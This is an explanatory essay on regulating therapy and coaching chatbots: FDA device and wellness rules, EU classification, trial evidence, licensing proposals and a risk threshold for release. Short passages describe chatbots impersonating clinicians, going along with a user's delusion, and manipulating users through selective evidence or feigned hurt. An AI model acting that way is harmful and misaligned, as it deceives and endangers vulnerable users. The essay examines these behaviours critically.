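# Regulating AI Systems Designed to Change Users' Beliefs and Behavior

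## What these systems are and when they count as medical devices

Therapy and coaching chatbots are AI systems that companies build to change how people think, feel or behave. A user describes a worry, a habit or a low mood, and the chatbot replies with questions, exercises and encouragement meant to shift it. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency that reviews drugs and medical devices, requires companies that make software for treating psychiatric disorders to show that it works and to report harms. A company that sells a chatbot for wellness, or for no stated purpose, can offer much the same conversation without meeting either requirement. The dispute is over the evidential standard, meaning the kind and amount of proof that a rule demands before or after a product goes on sale. At present that standard depends far more on the seller's claims about a chatbot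 than on its effects on users.

### Four kinds of chatbot

A therapy chatbot is a conversational AI system that its maker offers to relieve psychological distress or treat a mental disorder. A coaching chatbot addresses habits, goals or ways of thinking, and its maker does not claim that it treats a disorder. A companion chatbot offers an ongoing relationship with an invented character who acts as a friend, partner or confidant. General-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, are not offered for any particular use. A digital therapeutic is software that delivers a treatment for a diagnosed condition and that regulators classify as a medical device.

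Many people use general-purpose chatbots for emotional support. Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, a law firm's newsletter item, cites a 2025 Harvard Business Review ranking that put therapy and companionship first among the uses of generative AI. It also cites OpenAI's disclosure that more than a million people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide. A chatbot's name is a poor guide to whether regulators have checked it. *Reaching the last mile?* (Marsfeldt, Kasl and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 1,055 customised health chatbots available in September 2024. About 59 percent posed as a medical expert, with words like "Doctor" or "Therapist" in the name or description, and none had approval from the European, US or Australian device regulators.

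Unlike general-purpose chatbots, therapy and coaching chatbots are designed to change the user. In a common exercise from cognitive behavioral therapy, a talking treatment that works on habits of thought, the user writes down a belief such as "everyone at work thinks I'm useless", lists the evidence for and against it, and then rewrites it. The exercise fails if the user's belief doesn't change. Someone who asks a general-purpose chatbot to draft a resignation letter may also end up seeing their boss differently, but the system wasn't designed to cause that change, and the letter is just as good without it.

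The distinction is based on a system's purpose, which is a poor guide to how much the system changes people. Months of talking with an AI companion may well change a person more than a week of exercises. One product can also fall on both sides of the distinction. For example, a company might train its general-purpose model to steer distressed users toward calmer readings of their situation, even though the rest of the product has no such aim. It therefore helps to consider each function separately. US device law does the same, since Congress wrote its exclusions for software functions, and one app can contain several.

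### The device definition and intended use

US law has no category for software designed to change beliefs or behavior, but it does have one for medical devices, which it defines by their intended purpose. FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), a briefing paper for the agency's outside advisers, sets out the parts of the definition relevant to chatbots. A product is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or any function of the body by non-chemical means. On a broad reading, the second criterion could cover any relaxation app, since calming someone down slows their pulse.

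Congress ruled out much of that reading in December 2016. The 21st Century Cures Act removed from the device definition any software function that is intended "for maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle" and is unrelated to diagnosing, treating or preventing a disease. A meditation timer meets both conditions, but a program that encourages exercise to treat depression fails the second.

Whether a system counts as a medical device then depends on its intended use, the purpose its maker gives it. The regulation, eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses*, defines this as the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for the labeling. Regulators infer that intent from outward evidence and need not find out what the maker privately had in mind. The evidence includes the company's statements, the product's design and the circumstances in which the company distributes it. Sidley's *Five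 Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use Could Affect Consumer* (2021) traces the wording about design to a 2021 rule and lists other evidence that can bear on intent, including internal company documents, consumers' own intent and a product's well-known uses and abuses.

Under the regulation's current wording, the FDA could call a chatbot a device because of how it works, but the case law points the other way. The National Law Review, discussing an earlier wording, found that courts had relied on the maker's promotional claims to decide intended use in all but a few unusual cases. A maker that doesn't promote its chatbot for medical use therefore has a good argument that the chatbot is not a device. The 2021 wording weakens that argument, and it is unclear how a court would treat a chatbot whose hidden instructions tell it to conduct therapy but whose advertising doesn't mention therapy.

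Most therapy and coaching chatbots run on a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model that often belongs to another company. In a 2024 paper on generative AI, the FDA noted that a medical device may query a model that is not itself a medical device.

### The wellness guidance

A company that wants to sell a mental health chatbot without FDA review usually relies on the category of general wellness products, which are for healthy living and make no claim to treat disease. FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), the guidance that replaced a 2019 version on January 6 of that year, covers a product if its maker intends it only for general wellness and it poses a low risk to users and others.

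Among claims that mention no disease, the FDA accepts those about relaxation, stress management, sleep, self-esteem, mental acuity, problem-solving and decision-making. It rejects claims that a product "helps treat an anxiety disorder" or will treat an eating disorder. A maker may still name a chronic condition if the claim says only that a healthy habit "may help to reduce the risk of" the condition or "may help living well with" it, and if medical opinion generally accepts the link. The agency's examples include software that tracks sleep, work and exercise and so "may help living well with anxiety", and software that coaches breathing and relaxation for people with migraine.

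The two sorts of claim seem to have different legal bases. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) notes that the statute excludes healthy-lifestyle software from the device definition, while other wellness products depend on the FDA's choice not to enforce. In the guidance, the FDA says that software that plays music to manage stress is not a device. It accepts a sun-exposure reminder that mentions skin cancer as a low-risk general wellness product, but does not say that the reminder is not a device. The difference matters because the FDA can withdraw a policy by publishing a new one, while only Congress can repeal the exclusion.

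The FDA's test for low risk fits chatbots badly. It asks whether a product is invasive, whether it is implanted, and whether it involves "an intervention or technology" that may be unsafe without specific regulatory controls. The examples of products that fail are sunlamps, implants, lasers, electrical nerve stimulators and blood draws. A chatbot is neither invasive nor implanted. The agency also recommends considering whether it actively regulates products of the same type. Because it regulates computerized behavioral therapy, it could argue that a chatbot running a full course of therapy under a stress-management label is not low risk. But the statutory exclusion, as the FDA quotes it, contains no risk condition, so a maker whose claims stay well clear of disease could reply that the test does not apply to its product.

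The January 2026 revision did little to settle any of this because it was aimed at wearable sensors. It mostly explains when a wristband may display estimates of blood pressure or similar readings. Foley's *Digital Health Policy* gives as background a 2025 warning letter to the wearables company WHOOP that left the industry unsure which claims were safe. Loeb & Loeb's *FDA Updates Its General Wellness Device Framework* (2026) lists the overall definition of a wellness product among the things that did not change. *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?* (Moen, 2026), a status page run by the app maker Veisund, notes that the revision never mentions AI.

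The FDA has added a passage that could still exclude some chatbots from the policy. Under it, a product falls outside the policy if its "labeling, advertising, user interface, or functionality" includes references to specific diseases or guidance on treatment. The passage follows the discussion of sensors, and read literally it conflicts with the permission to mention anxiety or migraine. But a chatbot's interface consists of the text it generates, so a maker could keep the word "depression" out of its advertising and still fall outside the policy if the chatbot tells a user that they sound depressed and should try behavioral activation.

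The FDA does not intend to examine whether products covered by the policy are devices or whether they meet the rules on registration, labeling, manufacturing quality and harm reporting. It adds that a product's inclusion in the policy is not evidence that it is safe or that it works.

### Enforcement discretion

Some products meet the legal definition of a medical device, but the FDA has announced that it will not enforce the requirements that apply to them. This policy is called enforcement discretion. In slides from its 2025 advisory meeting, the FDA (2025) compared three similar apps. An app that offers daily motivational tips to reduce stress is not a device. An app that helps people with diagnosed anxiety keep up their coping skills, through a "Skill of the Day" they can open when anxiety rises, is a device under enforcement discretion. An app that provides computerized behavioral therapy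 for psychiatric disorders gets full oversight.

The FDA's published list of examples extends the skill-of-the-day case to post-traumatic stress disorder, depression and obsessive-compulsive disorder, and also allows audio messages. The briefing paper adds software that gives educational information, reminders or motivational guidance to people recovering from addiction. In both cases, the software relates to a condition the users have been diagnosed with. The agency does not enforce device requirements for these functions because it considers them low risk.

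According to the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025), a US think tank, the FDA does not expect makers of such software to apply for review or even to register the product. NIH's *FDA's Enforcement Discretion Policy* (2024) still advises them to follow testing standards and run a quality management system, though neither is required. The FDA's policy also applies only "at this time".

The FDA's examples suit software with fixed content, where someone can read every skill and reminder before release. A chatbot built on a language model can start with the skill of the day and then talk for an hour about whatever the user raises. The examples don't make clear when in that conversation the low-risk function would end.

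### Device classes and routes to market

The FDA's requirements for the devices it oversees depend on risk. Class I devices carry the lowest risk. Their makers must follow general controls, such as registering the product, running a quality system and reporting certain harms, but mostly don't need premarket authorization, the FDA's permission to sell a device. Class II devices carry moderate risk and must also meet special controls written for each type of device, which may include clinical data, software testing and required warnings. Software for behavioral therapy has its own special controls. Class III devices carry the highest risk, for which general and special controls are not enough. A maker can get premarket authorization in three ways.

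The 510(k) route is for low- to moderate-risk devices. The maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to a legally marketed "predicate", meaning as safe and effective, by comparing intended use, technology and, where needed, test results. IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Medical Device Authorization* counts 1,553 of the 1,614 entries on the FDA's list of AI devices, or 96 percent, as 510(k) clearances. The first cleared product to let patients talk with a large language model, the type of AI behind ChatGPT, took this route. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) identifies it as UpDoc, prescription software for managing insulin in adults, cleared on December 23, 2025. As Steptoe explains, UpDoc could enter the same product category as drug dose calculators because a fixed algorithm works out the insulin dose and the language model only handles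 the conversation. The maker of a therapy chatbot can't separate treatment from conversation in this way, because the conversation is the treatment.

De Novo classification is for low- to moderate-risk devices with no predicate. The maker has to show that the device is safe and effective without relying on an older product. If it succeeds, the FDA creates a new device type that later makers can cite in their own 510(k) applications. Only 40 of the listed AI devices took this route, but its influence is wider because the evidence behind the first product shapes what later ones have to match. Moen gives the example of EndeavorRx, a treatment for children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder that received De Novo authorization in June 2020 and created a classification that later products used.

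Premarket approval is the route for high-risk devices. The maker cannot rely on a predicate device and must show that its own device is safe and effective for the stated use. Makers of 21 of the AI devices used this route. The FDA lists it among the routes open to mental health software, though the recent psychiatric products that Moen tracks all came through 510(k).

### What the FDA has authorized

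No generative AI device for a mental health condition has FDA authorization. Moen counted 1,614 authorizations on the agency's list on September 29, 2026, and found none for such a device. A check dated October 25 in *can a chatbot diagnose you?* (Moen, 2026) also found no chatbot authorized to diagnose a mental disorder.

The FDA's list of authorized AI devices includes Canvas Dx and the EarliPoint System, two aids for diagnosing autism in children, and Moen finds six such entries. The FDA's 2025 briefing paper counts autism among the mental disorders, so its broader statement that none of the 1,200-plus authorized devices was for mental health uses is not quite accurate. These diagnostic aids give clinicians a statistical estimate and do not converse with anyone, so they do not contradict the FDA's narrower statement about generative AI.

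FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* list carries a notice that it is not comprehensive, because staff compile it mainly by searching public summaries for AI terms. The agency also has not yet tagged devices that contain language models. The list could therefore omit an authorized therapy chatbot, though the maker of the first one would almost certainly announce it.

As of November 2025, the FDA had authorized fewer than twenty mental health programs, all of them older-style, for conditions that include insomnia, depression, anxiety disorders and opioid use disorder. Most require a prescription. The agency has since published a discussion paper on generative AI devices in general and took comments on it until October 19, 2026.

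### The vocabulary of evidence

Showing that such a product works normally requires a randomized trial, which randomly assigns people to the product or a comparison group. With enough people, the groups start out alike, so a difference at the end is probably due to the product. That difference can come from the product's therapeutic content, the attention users receive, the novelty, or their hope of getting better. What the comparison group receives determines which of these effects the trial can separate.

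*Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms* (Xi, 2026) summarizes a trial by Heinz and colleagues of a generative AI chatbot for adults with clinically significant depression or anxiety or a raised risk of eating disorders. Users improved more than people on a waitlist, who got nothing until the trial ended. This is good evidence that having the chatbot is better than having nothing, and the summary gives the study its top evidence rating. But the trial can't show whether the therapy in the chatbot caused the difference, since people on a waitlist know they are waiting and those with an app expect to improve.

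A sham control is a comparison product that looks and feels like the treatment but lacks its active part. The FDA favors sham or other active controls in this field because people in behavioral health studies often improve on a placebo. It wants the two products matched on time spent, ease of use, look and non-therapeutic content, so that participants can't guess which they have. This is feasible for a game or a set of lessons but harder for a chatbot, because a sham that lets users talk and replies sympathetically may be doing some of what a therapist does.

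Researchers report the result as an effect size, which is the difference between the groups divided by the spread of scores:

$$d = \frac{\text{mean of control group} - \text{mean of treated group}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

Suppose that on a depression scale where lower is better, the chatbot group ends at 10, the control group at 13, and the standard deviation is 6. Dividing the 3-point difference by the standard deviation gives $d = 0.5$. This lets readers compare trials that used different scales, but it doesn't correct for differences between control groups. The same chatbot could score 0.5 against a waitlist and close to zero against a good sham treatment.

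An adverse event is a harm that occurs during use of a product, whether or not the product caused it. If a participant attempts suicide in the third week of a trial, investigators record it even if the person had just lost a job. The definition deliberately leaves out cause because investigators are badly placed to judge what caused a single event and can compare rates between the groups later. After a device goes on sale, manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must report certain adverse events to the FDA, while patients and clinicians may report them voluntarily.

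Postmarket surveillance is the systematic collection of safety and performance data after a product's release. Trials are short and enroll selected people, so rare harms often appear only later. Another reason to monitor generative AI products is that their behavior may change after the trial.

### How EU law draws the line

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation also classifies products by their intended purpose, which the manufacturer declares and regulators assess. Marsfeldt and colleagues give the example of a wooden stick, which is a food accessory in a popsicle but a medical device when its maker sells it for holding down the tongue during an examination. They consider general-purpose chatbots to be outside the regulation because these systems have no medical purpose.

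If software counts as a medical device, an EU provision known as Rule 11 usually determines its class. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or therapy is class IIa, rising to IIb if an error could cause serious deterioration and to III if an error could cause death or irreversible harm. Software that monitors physiological processes is generally class IIa, or IIb if an error in tracking vital signs could put somebody in immediate danger. Software that meets none of these conditions is class I, and its makers can certify it themselves and rely on published literature. From class IIa upward, makers need clinical evidence and a review by a notified body, an independent organization that checks devices. The EU's AI Act also treats these systems as high-risk. Marsfeldt and colleagues also place in class III any software that treats people automatically without a clinician overseeing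 it. If that holds for psychological treatment, a stand-alone therapy chatbot would face Europe's strictest device review.

Small design decisions can affect whether a chatbot counts as a medical device. Two designers listed alternative ways to build each function of a chatbot for stroke survivors, and four legal scholars checked the legal consequences over three rounds. Three choices stood out, namely the role the chatbot adopts, how far its replies tell the user what to do, and whether it sends messages unprompted. A chatbot that gives general health information is probably an unregulated wellbeing app, but regulators may treat an answer tailored to the patient as a suggested treatment. In mental health, the equivalent change would be from explaining what panic attacks are to setting exercises for a user's panic based on their messages. These are expert interpretations, and no regulator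 or court has ruled on the design options, but they imply that in Europe a maker can give a chatbot a medical purpose through its design as well as its advertising.

### One chatbot, three descriptions

A chatbot might ask users to write down a worry, help them weigh the evidence for it, and offer a breathing exercise. Its developer could change the sales page without changing the model, instructions or screens.

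A chatbot sold "to manage stress" makes a claim that the FDA explicitly lists as general wellness. Because the software is unrelated to any disease, it is probably not a medical device. The maker needs no trial, registration or system for reporting harms to the agency, but it must keep its marketing consistent with that purpose. The chatbot could still lose this status if it starts naming disorders or recommending treatment for them in conversation.

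Software sold "to treat anxiety disorder" is a medical device, and its maker needs premarket authorization. The maker could claim equivalence to an existing behavioral therapy program through 510(k), but would have to defend comparing scripted lessons with freely generated conversation. Failing that, it could apply for De Novo classification. Either way, the FDA looks for a well-controlled trial in the intended patients, with outcomes fixed in advance and a plan for monitoring safety. Harm reporting begins once the product is on sale. The details of the claim also matter. For its 2025 advisory meeting, the FDA described a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with major depression and asked what would change if the maker sold it without a prescription, let it diagnose users itself, extended it to several conditions or offered it to children. The agency has not yet published rules that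 answer these questions.

If the chatbot is sold with no claim at all, it gives an anxious user the same replies as the other two versions, but the FDA would have to infer that it is meant to treat people. The agency could argue that a system designed to walk people through a recognized therapy exercise has that purpose, and it could support the argument with company documents or evidence of how people are known to use the product. But courts have long tended to decide such cases by what the seller said. Unless the FDA brings a case and wins, the maker owes the agency no evidence before release and no reports afterwards, although state chatbot laws may impose other duties.

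## Arguments about how much proof to require

Writers on therapy and coaching chatbots disagree about how much proof to require and what should trigger the requirement. Some defend the current approach, which relies on the maker's claims. Critics would replace that approach or add to it by considering what the system does, requiring a license like a clinician's, imposing light duties like those on dietary supplements, or requiring a human professional to supervise at all times.

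### Regulating by the maker's claims

A rule based on claims is predictable, because a company writes its own claims and so knows before launch which requirements apply. It is also cheap to enforce, because a regulator can check the claims by reading the advertising. And it is consistent with how the law treats other self-help. Bookshops have long sold unregulated wellness advice, podcasts now offer it too, and a chatbot might seem to be one more medium for it. Palmer and Schwan (2025) set out this argument in *Digital Mental Health Tools and AI Therapy Chatbots*, then reject it. They do grant that a lightly regulated market reaches people whom cost, distance or shame keeps away from therapists.

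Palmer and Schwan answer that a book can't adapt to the reader's mood or collect the reader's confessions. They also worry that people who can't reach a clinician end up with untested products from the app store, because the apps the FDA reviews mostly require a prescription and accompany a clinician's treatment. They call this the funneling problem. One of their examples is an app that claims to treat trauma and addiction by having users tap "energy meridians". But a claim to treat trauma already makes software a medical device, so the app's presence on the market points to poor enforcement. Woebot, a popular therapy chatbot, is a better example. Its maker advertised "evidence‐based behavioral health solutions" while a disclaimer said that the product was not intended to treat any disease.

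Defenders of light regulation can reply that lawsuits will deter bad sellers, but Palmer and Schwan doubt it. Users of a cheap app tend to quit rather than sue, and if a program helps 70 percent of people, a person it didn't help can hardly prove it was defective. Palmer and Schwan would keep the FDA's categories but add a voluntary certificate for safety, effectiveness and privacy, and have app stores tell users which products lack one.

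Others think the FDA could act without any new rule. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026), an essay by two student authors, concerns ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026 with a statement that it is not for diagnosis or treatment. The essay argues that the lack of guardrails against self-diagnosis is a design choice and therefore evidence of intended use. That reading stretches the law a long way, because if failing to prevent a medical use proved intent, search engines would also be medical devices.

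### Regulating by function

Max Ostermann and four colleagues argued in 2025 that regulators should treat language models with therapy-like functions as medical devices, with safety standards and continuous monitoring. According to *Virtual companions, real responsibility* (2025), TU Dresden's account of their article, some chatbots give therapy-like guidance or even impersonate licensed clinicians without approval. They argued that other chatbots should tell users they are not approved for mental health care and keep to basic, non-medical information.

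Usage figures support them, since much of the use involves products that make no health claims. *Mental Health Innovation Is Scaling Faster Than Accountability* (Zavaleta-Monestel, Herrera-Jiménez and Millán González, 2026) cites a poll in which 16 percent of US adults, and 28 percent of those under 30, had used AI for mental health information or advice in the past year. The heaviest users may also be the most vulnerable. *Generative AI as a de facto mental health provider* (Refoua, Gigi and colleagues, 2026) reports that 29.3 percent of 584 surveyed users of generative AI had sought emotional support or coping advice from it, as had 47 percent of those in severe distress. *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* (Bockting, Vasilakos and Figueroa, 2026) draws the broadest conclusion, that even general-purpose chatbots should count as high risk and undergo scientific evaluation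 before release.

A system's function is hard to define. App stores carry programs that promise to ease anxiety through prayer, meditation or journaling, and Palmer and Schwan find no clear line between these and therapy. Human practice doesn't provide one either, because therapists differ from others in their training, record-keeping and code of ethics rather than in any particular method. A broad test of function would cover prayer apps, but narrowing it to exclude them would miss ChatGPT.

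Seeking approval can also burden developers. Cooper, Guridi and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Responsible Design of AI for Mental Well-Being*, report that Woebot, which once operated in more than 120 countries, shut down while seeking FDA approval. One reason was that the agency hadn't worked out how to regulate such a system, and another was competition from makers of language-model products who never sought approval.

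Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues respond by proposing tiers of requirements. Makers of simple wellness tools would have to provide clear limits, privacy and a way to report problems. Tools that coach users or interpret symptoms would also need safety protocols and routes to human care. Only tools for treatment, diagnosis or autonomous monitoring would need independent evidence and formal harm reporting. Regulators would assign the tier when a product enters the market, revisit it whenever the maker materially changes the model, prompts or audience, and audit products after complaints. General-purpose chatbots would have basic duties, such as recognizing a crisis. The proposal addresses the cost better than the problem of definition, because somebody still has to decide whether a conversation is coaching or treatment.

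### Licensing the AI as clinicians are licensed

Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel proposed in JAMA in April 2026 that autonomous clinical AI should earn a license. Bergman described the process, using primary care as an example, in an interview on the University of Pennsylvania LDI page *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent*. The system would first have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the US medical licensing exam and on any relevant specialty exams. It would then work in a clinic while human clinicians reviewed its cases, much as a resident does. If it performed well, it would get a license for a defined scope in that setting, renewable every year or two. Congress would create a federal office to run the licensing.

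Licensing is attractive because a license can cover a system with a wide range of skills. Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) make a similar proposal in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, noting that the AI tools the FDA has cleared as devices mostly perform narrow, well-defined tasks. Under their plan, which Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* lays out in a table, a licensing board could also discipline a system by putting it on probation, ordering changes or revoking its license, and it would publish its decisions. Liability would shift from the supervising clinician to the developer as the system gained autonomy. Two policy groups have since drafted state bills along these lines. ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act* would make autonomous clinical AI a new class of healthcare provider. Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) adds a finding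 that regulation must not protect the economic interests of human practitioners.

The exam is the weak point of licensing AI for psychotherapy. A model can answer every question about cognitive behavioral therapy and still agree with a user's delusion in the fifth week of therapy. A human license also depends on facts that no exam measures, namely that the person who passed is the one who does the work and can lose a livelihood. A company can replace its model overnight. The licensing proposals don't rely on the exam alone, since they also require supervised practice, and Bressman and colleagues would repeat the tests every year. But yearly testing is too infrequent for software that changes monthly, so a workable license would have to apply to a particular version.

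Federal officials are also considering a competency approach, and Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* describes doubts among legal experts about the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job. A statute of the kind Bergman wants would settle the question of authority, but it would do less to regulate coaching chatbots. Human life coaches in the US need no license, so a maker could avoid the scheme by calling its product a coach. The proof required would then again depend on the maker's claims.

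### Treating it like a supplement or a yoga teacher

Cooper and colleagues looked for a standard that makers could meet. They interviewed 24 experts in health technology, ethics, policy and clinical care, and read more than 100 policy documents. They then sorted mental well-being tools by what the maker guarantees and by whether the tool's design can undermine the delivery of its "active ingredient". An active ingredient is a mechanism with proven benefits, such as cognitive behavioral therapy.

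| | Design can't spoil the ingredient | Design can spoil or improve it |
|---|---|---|
| **Guarantees relief of a specific condition** | Over-the-counter drug | Primary care provider |
| **Promises general improvement only** | Nutritional supplement | Yoga instructor |

A supplement maker owes buyers honest and complete information, and most of the experts interviewed thought adults were then responsible for their own choices. A yoga instructor can teach well or badly but doesn't guarantee that anyone's back will improve. For tools like these, the experts cared less about whether the product worked than about whether it replaced psychiatric care a user needed or contact with friends. A regulator who accepted the comparison with supplements and yoga would therefore want evidence about who uses the chatbot and what they give up for it, more than symptom scores.

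The experts disagreed over whether regulating chatbots like dietary supplements was good enough. Some would accept an ineffective product if it harmed nobody, while others thought limited usefulness was reason enough to reject it. One doubted that labels would change behavior, since people eat Oreos and potato chips despite the nutrition facts on the package. Palmer and Schwan add that supplement companies often treat legal penalties as a cost of doing business. The analogy is also flawed because a laboratory can measure the vitamin C in a tablet but not the amount of therapy in a chatbot. Trials of cognitive behavioral therapy with human therapists don't show that a language model told to use the therapy will do so consistently.

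Cooper and colleagues accept that requiring only a proven ingredient may be too lenient, but point out that many existing products don't meet even that standard. They would also test how every tool that people might use for mental well-being detects suicidal thinking and gets the user to human care. The clinicians they interviewed called such features "non-negotiable".

### Allowing no unsupervised AI therapy

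The strictest position is that no chatbot should treat people on its own. *Public Health Risk Management, Policy, and Ethical Imperatives* recommends that a licensed professional oversee or review every AI interaction concerning mental health, and some US states have passed bans. One argument for this position is safety, and another is that therapy requires someone who cares. *How digital medicine redefines the landscape of care* holds that human therapists can care for others, while machines can only simulate some of the conditions of care. If that difference is decisive, no trial result could justify an AI therapist, because trials measure outcomes, not whether the therapist cares. *Waiting for a digital therapist* also starts from the missing relationship, but treats it as a challenge for designers rather than a reason to rule out AI therapists.

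Some countries have too few psychiatrists to supervise every conversation with a popular chatbot. Refoua and colleagues report that Kenya has roughly 100 psychiatrists for 50 million people. A ban in such a country would leave people with nothing, or with a general-purpose chatbot that nobody supervises.

Supervision might also make care worse. A JAMA essay by Emanuel and three co-authors in August 2026, quoted in Medical Economics, argues that where AI alone consistently outperforms humans, adding humans to correct its errors tends to lower its performance. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, disagreed in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), saying that for now physicians "have to be in the loop". The essay is about cognitive tasks in medicine, and its argument applies to therapy only if researchers can establish that the AI is consistently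 better. That is hard in therapy, which lacks the agreed right answers that many diagnoses have. The shortage of clinicians is a more serious problem for those who want professionals to supervise AI therapy. They could settle for having professionals review only the conversations that a system flags as risky, but the rest of the therapy would then be unsupervised.

### Why changing beliefs is a special case

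All these positions draw on the regulation of drugs, devices or professions, where it is usually clear what counts as getting better. A patient on a blood pressure drug can check the result with a cuff, but someone whose beliefs have changed has to judge the change using the new beliefs. If a chatbot persuades a user that her family is toxic, she will probably think it was insightful, whether or not it was right. *AI and My Values (2026)*, a study based on interviews with users, argues that conversational AI can shape people's self-concept in ways they cannot fully perceive or evaluate.

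User satisfaction is therefore weak evidence, even when it is widespread. In a US survey of people aged 12 to 21, cited by Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues, 91.7 percent of those who asked chatbots for mental health advice found it somewhat or very helpful. But 63.3 percent had told nobody about it, so no friend or parent knew to watch for a change for the worse. Clients of human therapists can't fully judge their own changes either, but their therapists answer to a licensing board.

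Somebody also has to decide which beliefs count as improved. Facts about the office can help assess a belief like "everyone at work thinks I'm useless", but no such facts settle whether a user should forgive his father or leave his church. Palmer and Schwan imagine a fundamentalist group that hides its affiliation behind a therapy chatbot and recruits distressed users. A convert might well score lower on a depression scale, and a trial that measured only depression would count that as a success. *The algorithmic patient* similarly criticizes the habit of judging AI therapy by symptom reduction and reported satisfaction, on the grounds that many accounts of therapy attribute healing to the relationship itself.

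Letting users choose their own goals has limited benefit. Character.ai users can set how readily a chatbot challenges them, which Palmer and Schwan compare to letting a conspiracy theorist pick the fact checkers. If the developer chooses the goals instead, they reflect the developer's values or those in the training data. Refoua and colleagues warn that models trained mostly on Western text may draw users from other cultures toward Western ways of expressing emotion. Human counselors have a professional duty not to impose their values on clients.

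Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from both coercion and rational persuasion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation (2026)* defines rational persuasion as influence that has transparent goals, relies on facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and succeeds only if the evidence survives the person's scrutiny. Manipulation deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* raises the question of whether every influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion is manipulation. If so, much ordinary therapy would qualify, since breathing exercises and a warm tone influence people without giving them reasons to believe anything.

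Philosophers disagree about what makes influence manipulative. Some say it is hidden, some say it bypasses reason, and some say it involves trickery, where the manipulator tries to get a person to believe, want or feel something that the manipulator thinks is a mistake. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls the trickery account the most influential but argues that it also fails. Accounts that depend on a manipulator's intentions fit chatbots poorly, because a chatbot can influence someone without any identifiable human having intended it, as *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) notes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says researchers still disagree about how to separate manipulation from legitimate influence.

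Some cases can be judged without a theory. Suppose three chatbots try to relieve a user's worry about work. One helps the user list the evidence on both sides. Another mentions only the reassuring evidence, all of it true. The third acts hurt whenever the user skips a session. All three might reduce the user's anxiety, but the user agreed only to get help with it, not to selective evidence or feigned hurt. A rough test is whether the method would still work, and the user still accept it, after an honest explanation. Gradual exposure to a feared situation passes, since therapists routinely explain it beforehand, while feigned hurt probably fails. The EU bans some manipulative AI outright, but a regulator applying any such test needs transcripts and the model's instructions, because an improvement in symptoms looks the same whichever method produced it.

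### A rule for release under uncertainty

The experts whom Cooper and colleagues interviewed agreed that a chatbot's risks should be commensurate with its benefits, but not on what "commensurate" means. A simple expected-value rule makes the idea precise. Let $p$ be the regulator's confidence that a chatbot does more good than harm, $B$ the benefit per user if it does, and $H$ the harm per user if it doesn't. If withholding the product leaves everyone as they are, the regulator should allow release when

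$$pB > (1-p)H, \quad\text{which means}\quad p > \frac{H}{B+H}.$$

If the possible harm is four times the benefit, the threshold is $4/(1+4)$, or 80 percent, and if the two are equal, it is 50 percent. Here $p$ is the probability, given all the evidence, that the product is good for people, not the $p$-value that researchers report from a trial.

Untreated illness changes the calculation, because people who go without help often get worse. Let $D$ be how much worse off users become if the product is withheld, with $B$ and $H$ still measured from their present condition. The threshold becomes

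$$p > \frac{H-D}{B+H}.$$

With $B=1$, $H=4$ and $D=1$, the threshold falls from 80 to 60 percent. For people who would otherwise see a good therapist and improve, $D$ is negative, and at $D=-0.5$ the threshold rises to 90 percent. The same chatbot could reasonably face a lower threshold in Latin America and the Caribbean than in a city with many therapists. Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues put the region's treatment gap for mental disorders at more than 77.9 percent. But many people without a therapist now use a general-purpose chatbot, so $D$ has to reflect how they fare with that rather than with nothing.

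Reversibility lowers $H$. If monitoring lets the regulator withdraw a bad product after a quarter of the harm has occurred, $H$ drops from 4 to 1 and the original threshold drops from 80 to 50 percent. This is the best argument for approving early and watching closely. It applies to a chatbot that wastes people's time, but not when the harm is suicide, and only doubtfully to changed beliefs, since users may not notice the harm and withdrawing the app doesn't restore their earlier beliefs.

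The number of users does not by itself change the threshold, because it multiplies both sides of the comparison equally. It does change how much it is worth spending to find out more. At 85 percent confidence, with $B=1$, $H=4$ and $D=0$, release has an expected gain of $0.85 - 0.60 = 0.25$ per user. A trial that revealed the truth with certainty would raise this to 0.85, because the regulator would then release only a good product. The gain from the trial is 0.6 per user, or 600 units for a thousand users and 4.8 million for eight million, while the trial costs about the same either way. However, the loss from waiting for the result also grows with the number of people waiting. Scale can also raise $H$ itself, because one flawed model makes the same mistake with everyone, whereas a thousand therapists make different ones. Some harms, such as a general loss of human company, may also grow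 faster than the number of users.

Even with better data, the rule would treat a product as good or bad for everybody, when a chatbot may help most people a little and harm a few terribly. If it harms one user in a thousand, the average effect is still positive as long as that harm is less than 999 times the benefit to each of the others. Cooper and colleagues found that their experts disagreed on this point. A psychiatric nurse practitioner compared the tradeoff to that of lamotrigine, a drug for bipolar disorder with about a one in 1,000 chance of a skin reaction that can be fatal. A design researcher, thinking of a teenager's suicide after conversations on Character.ai, asked whether population averages were the best anyone could do. The nurse practitioner's patients are told about the risk and can refuse the drug, but chatbot users usually haven't had the risks explained to them.

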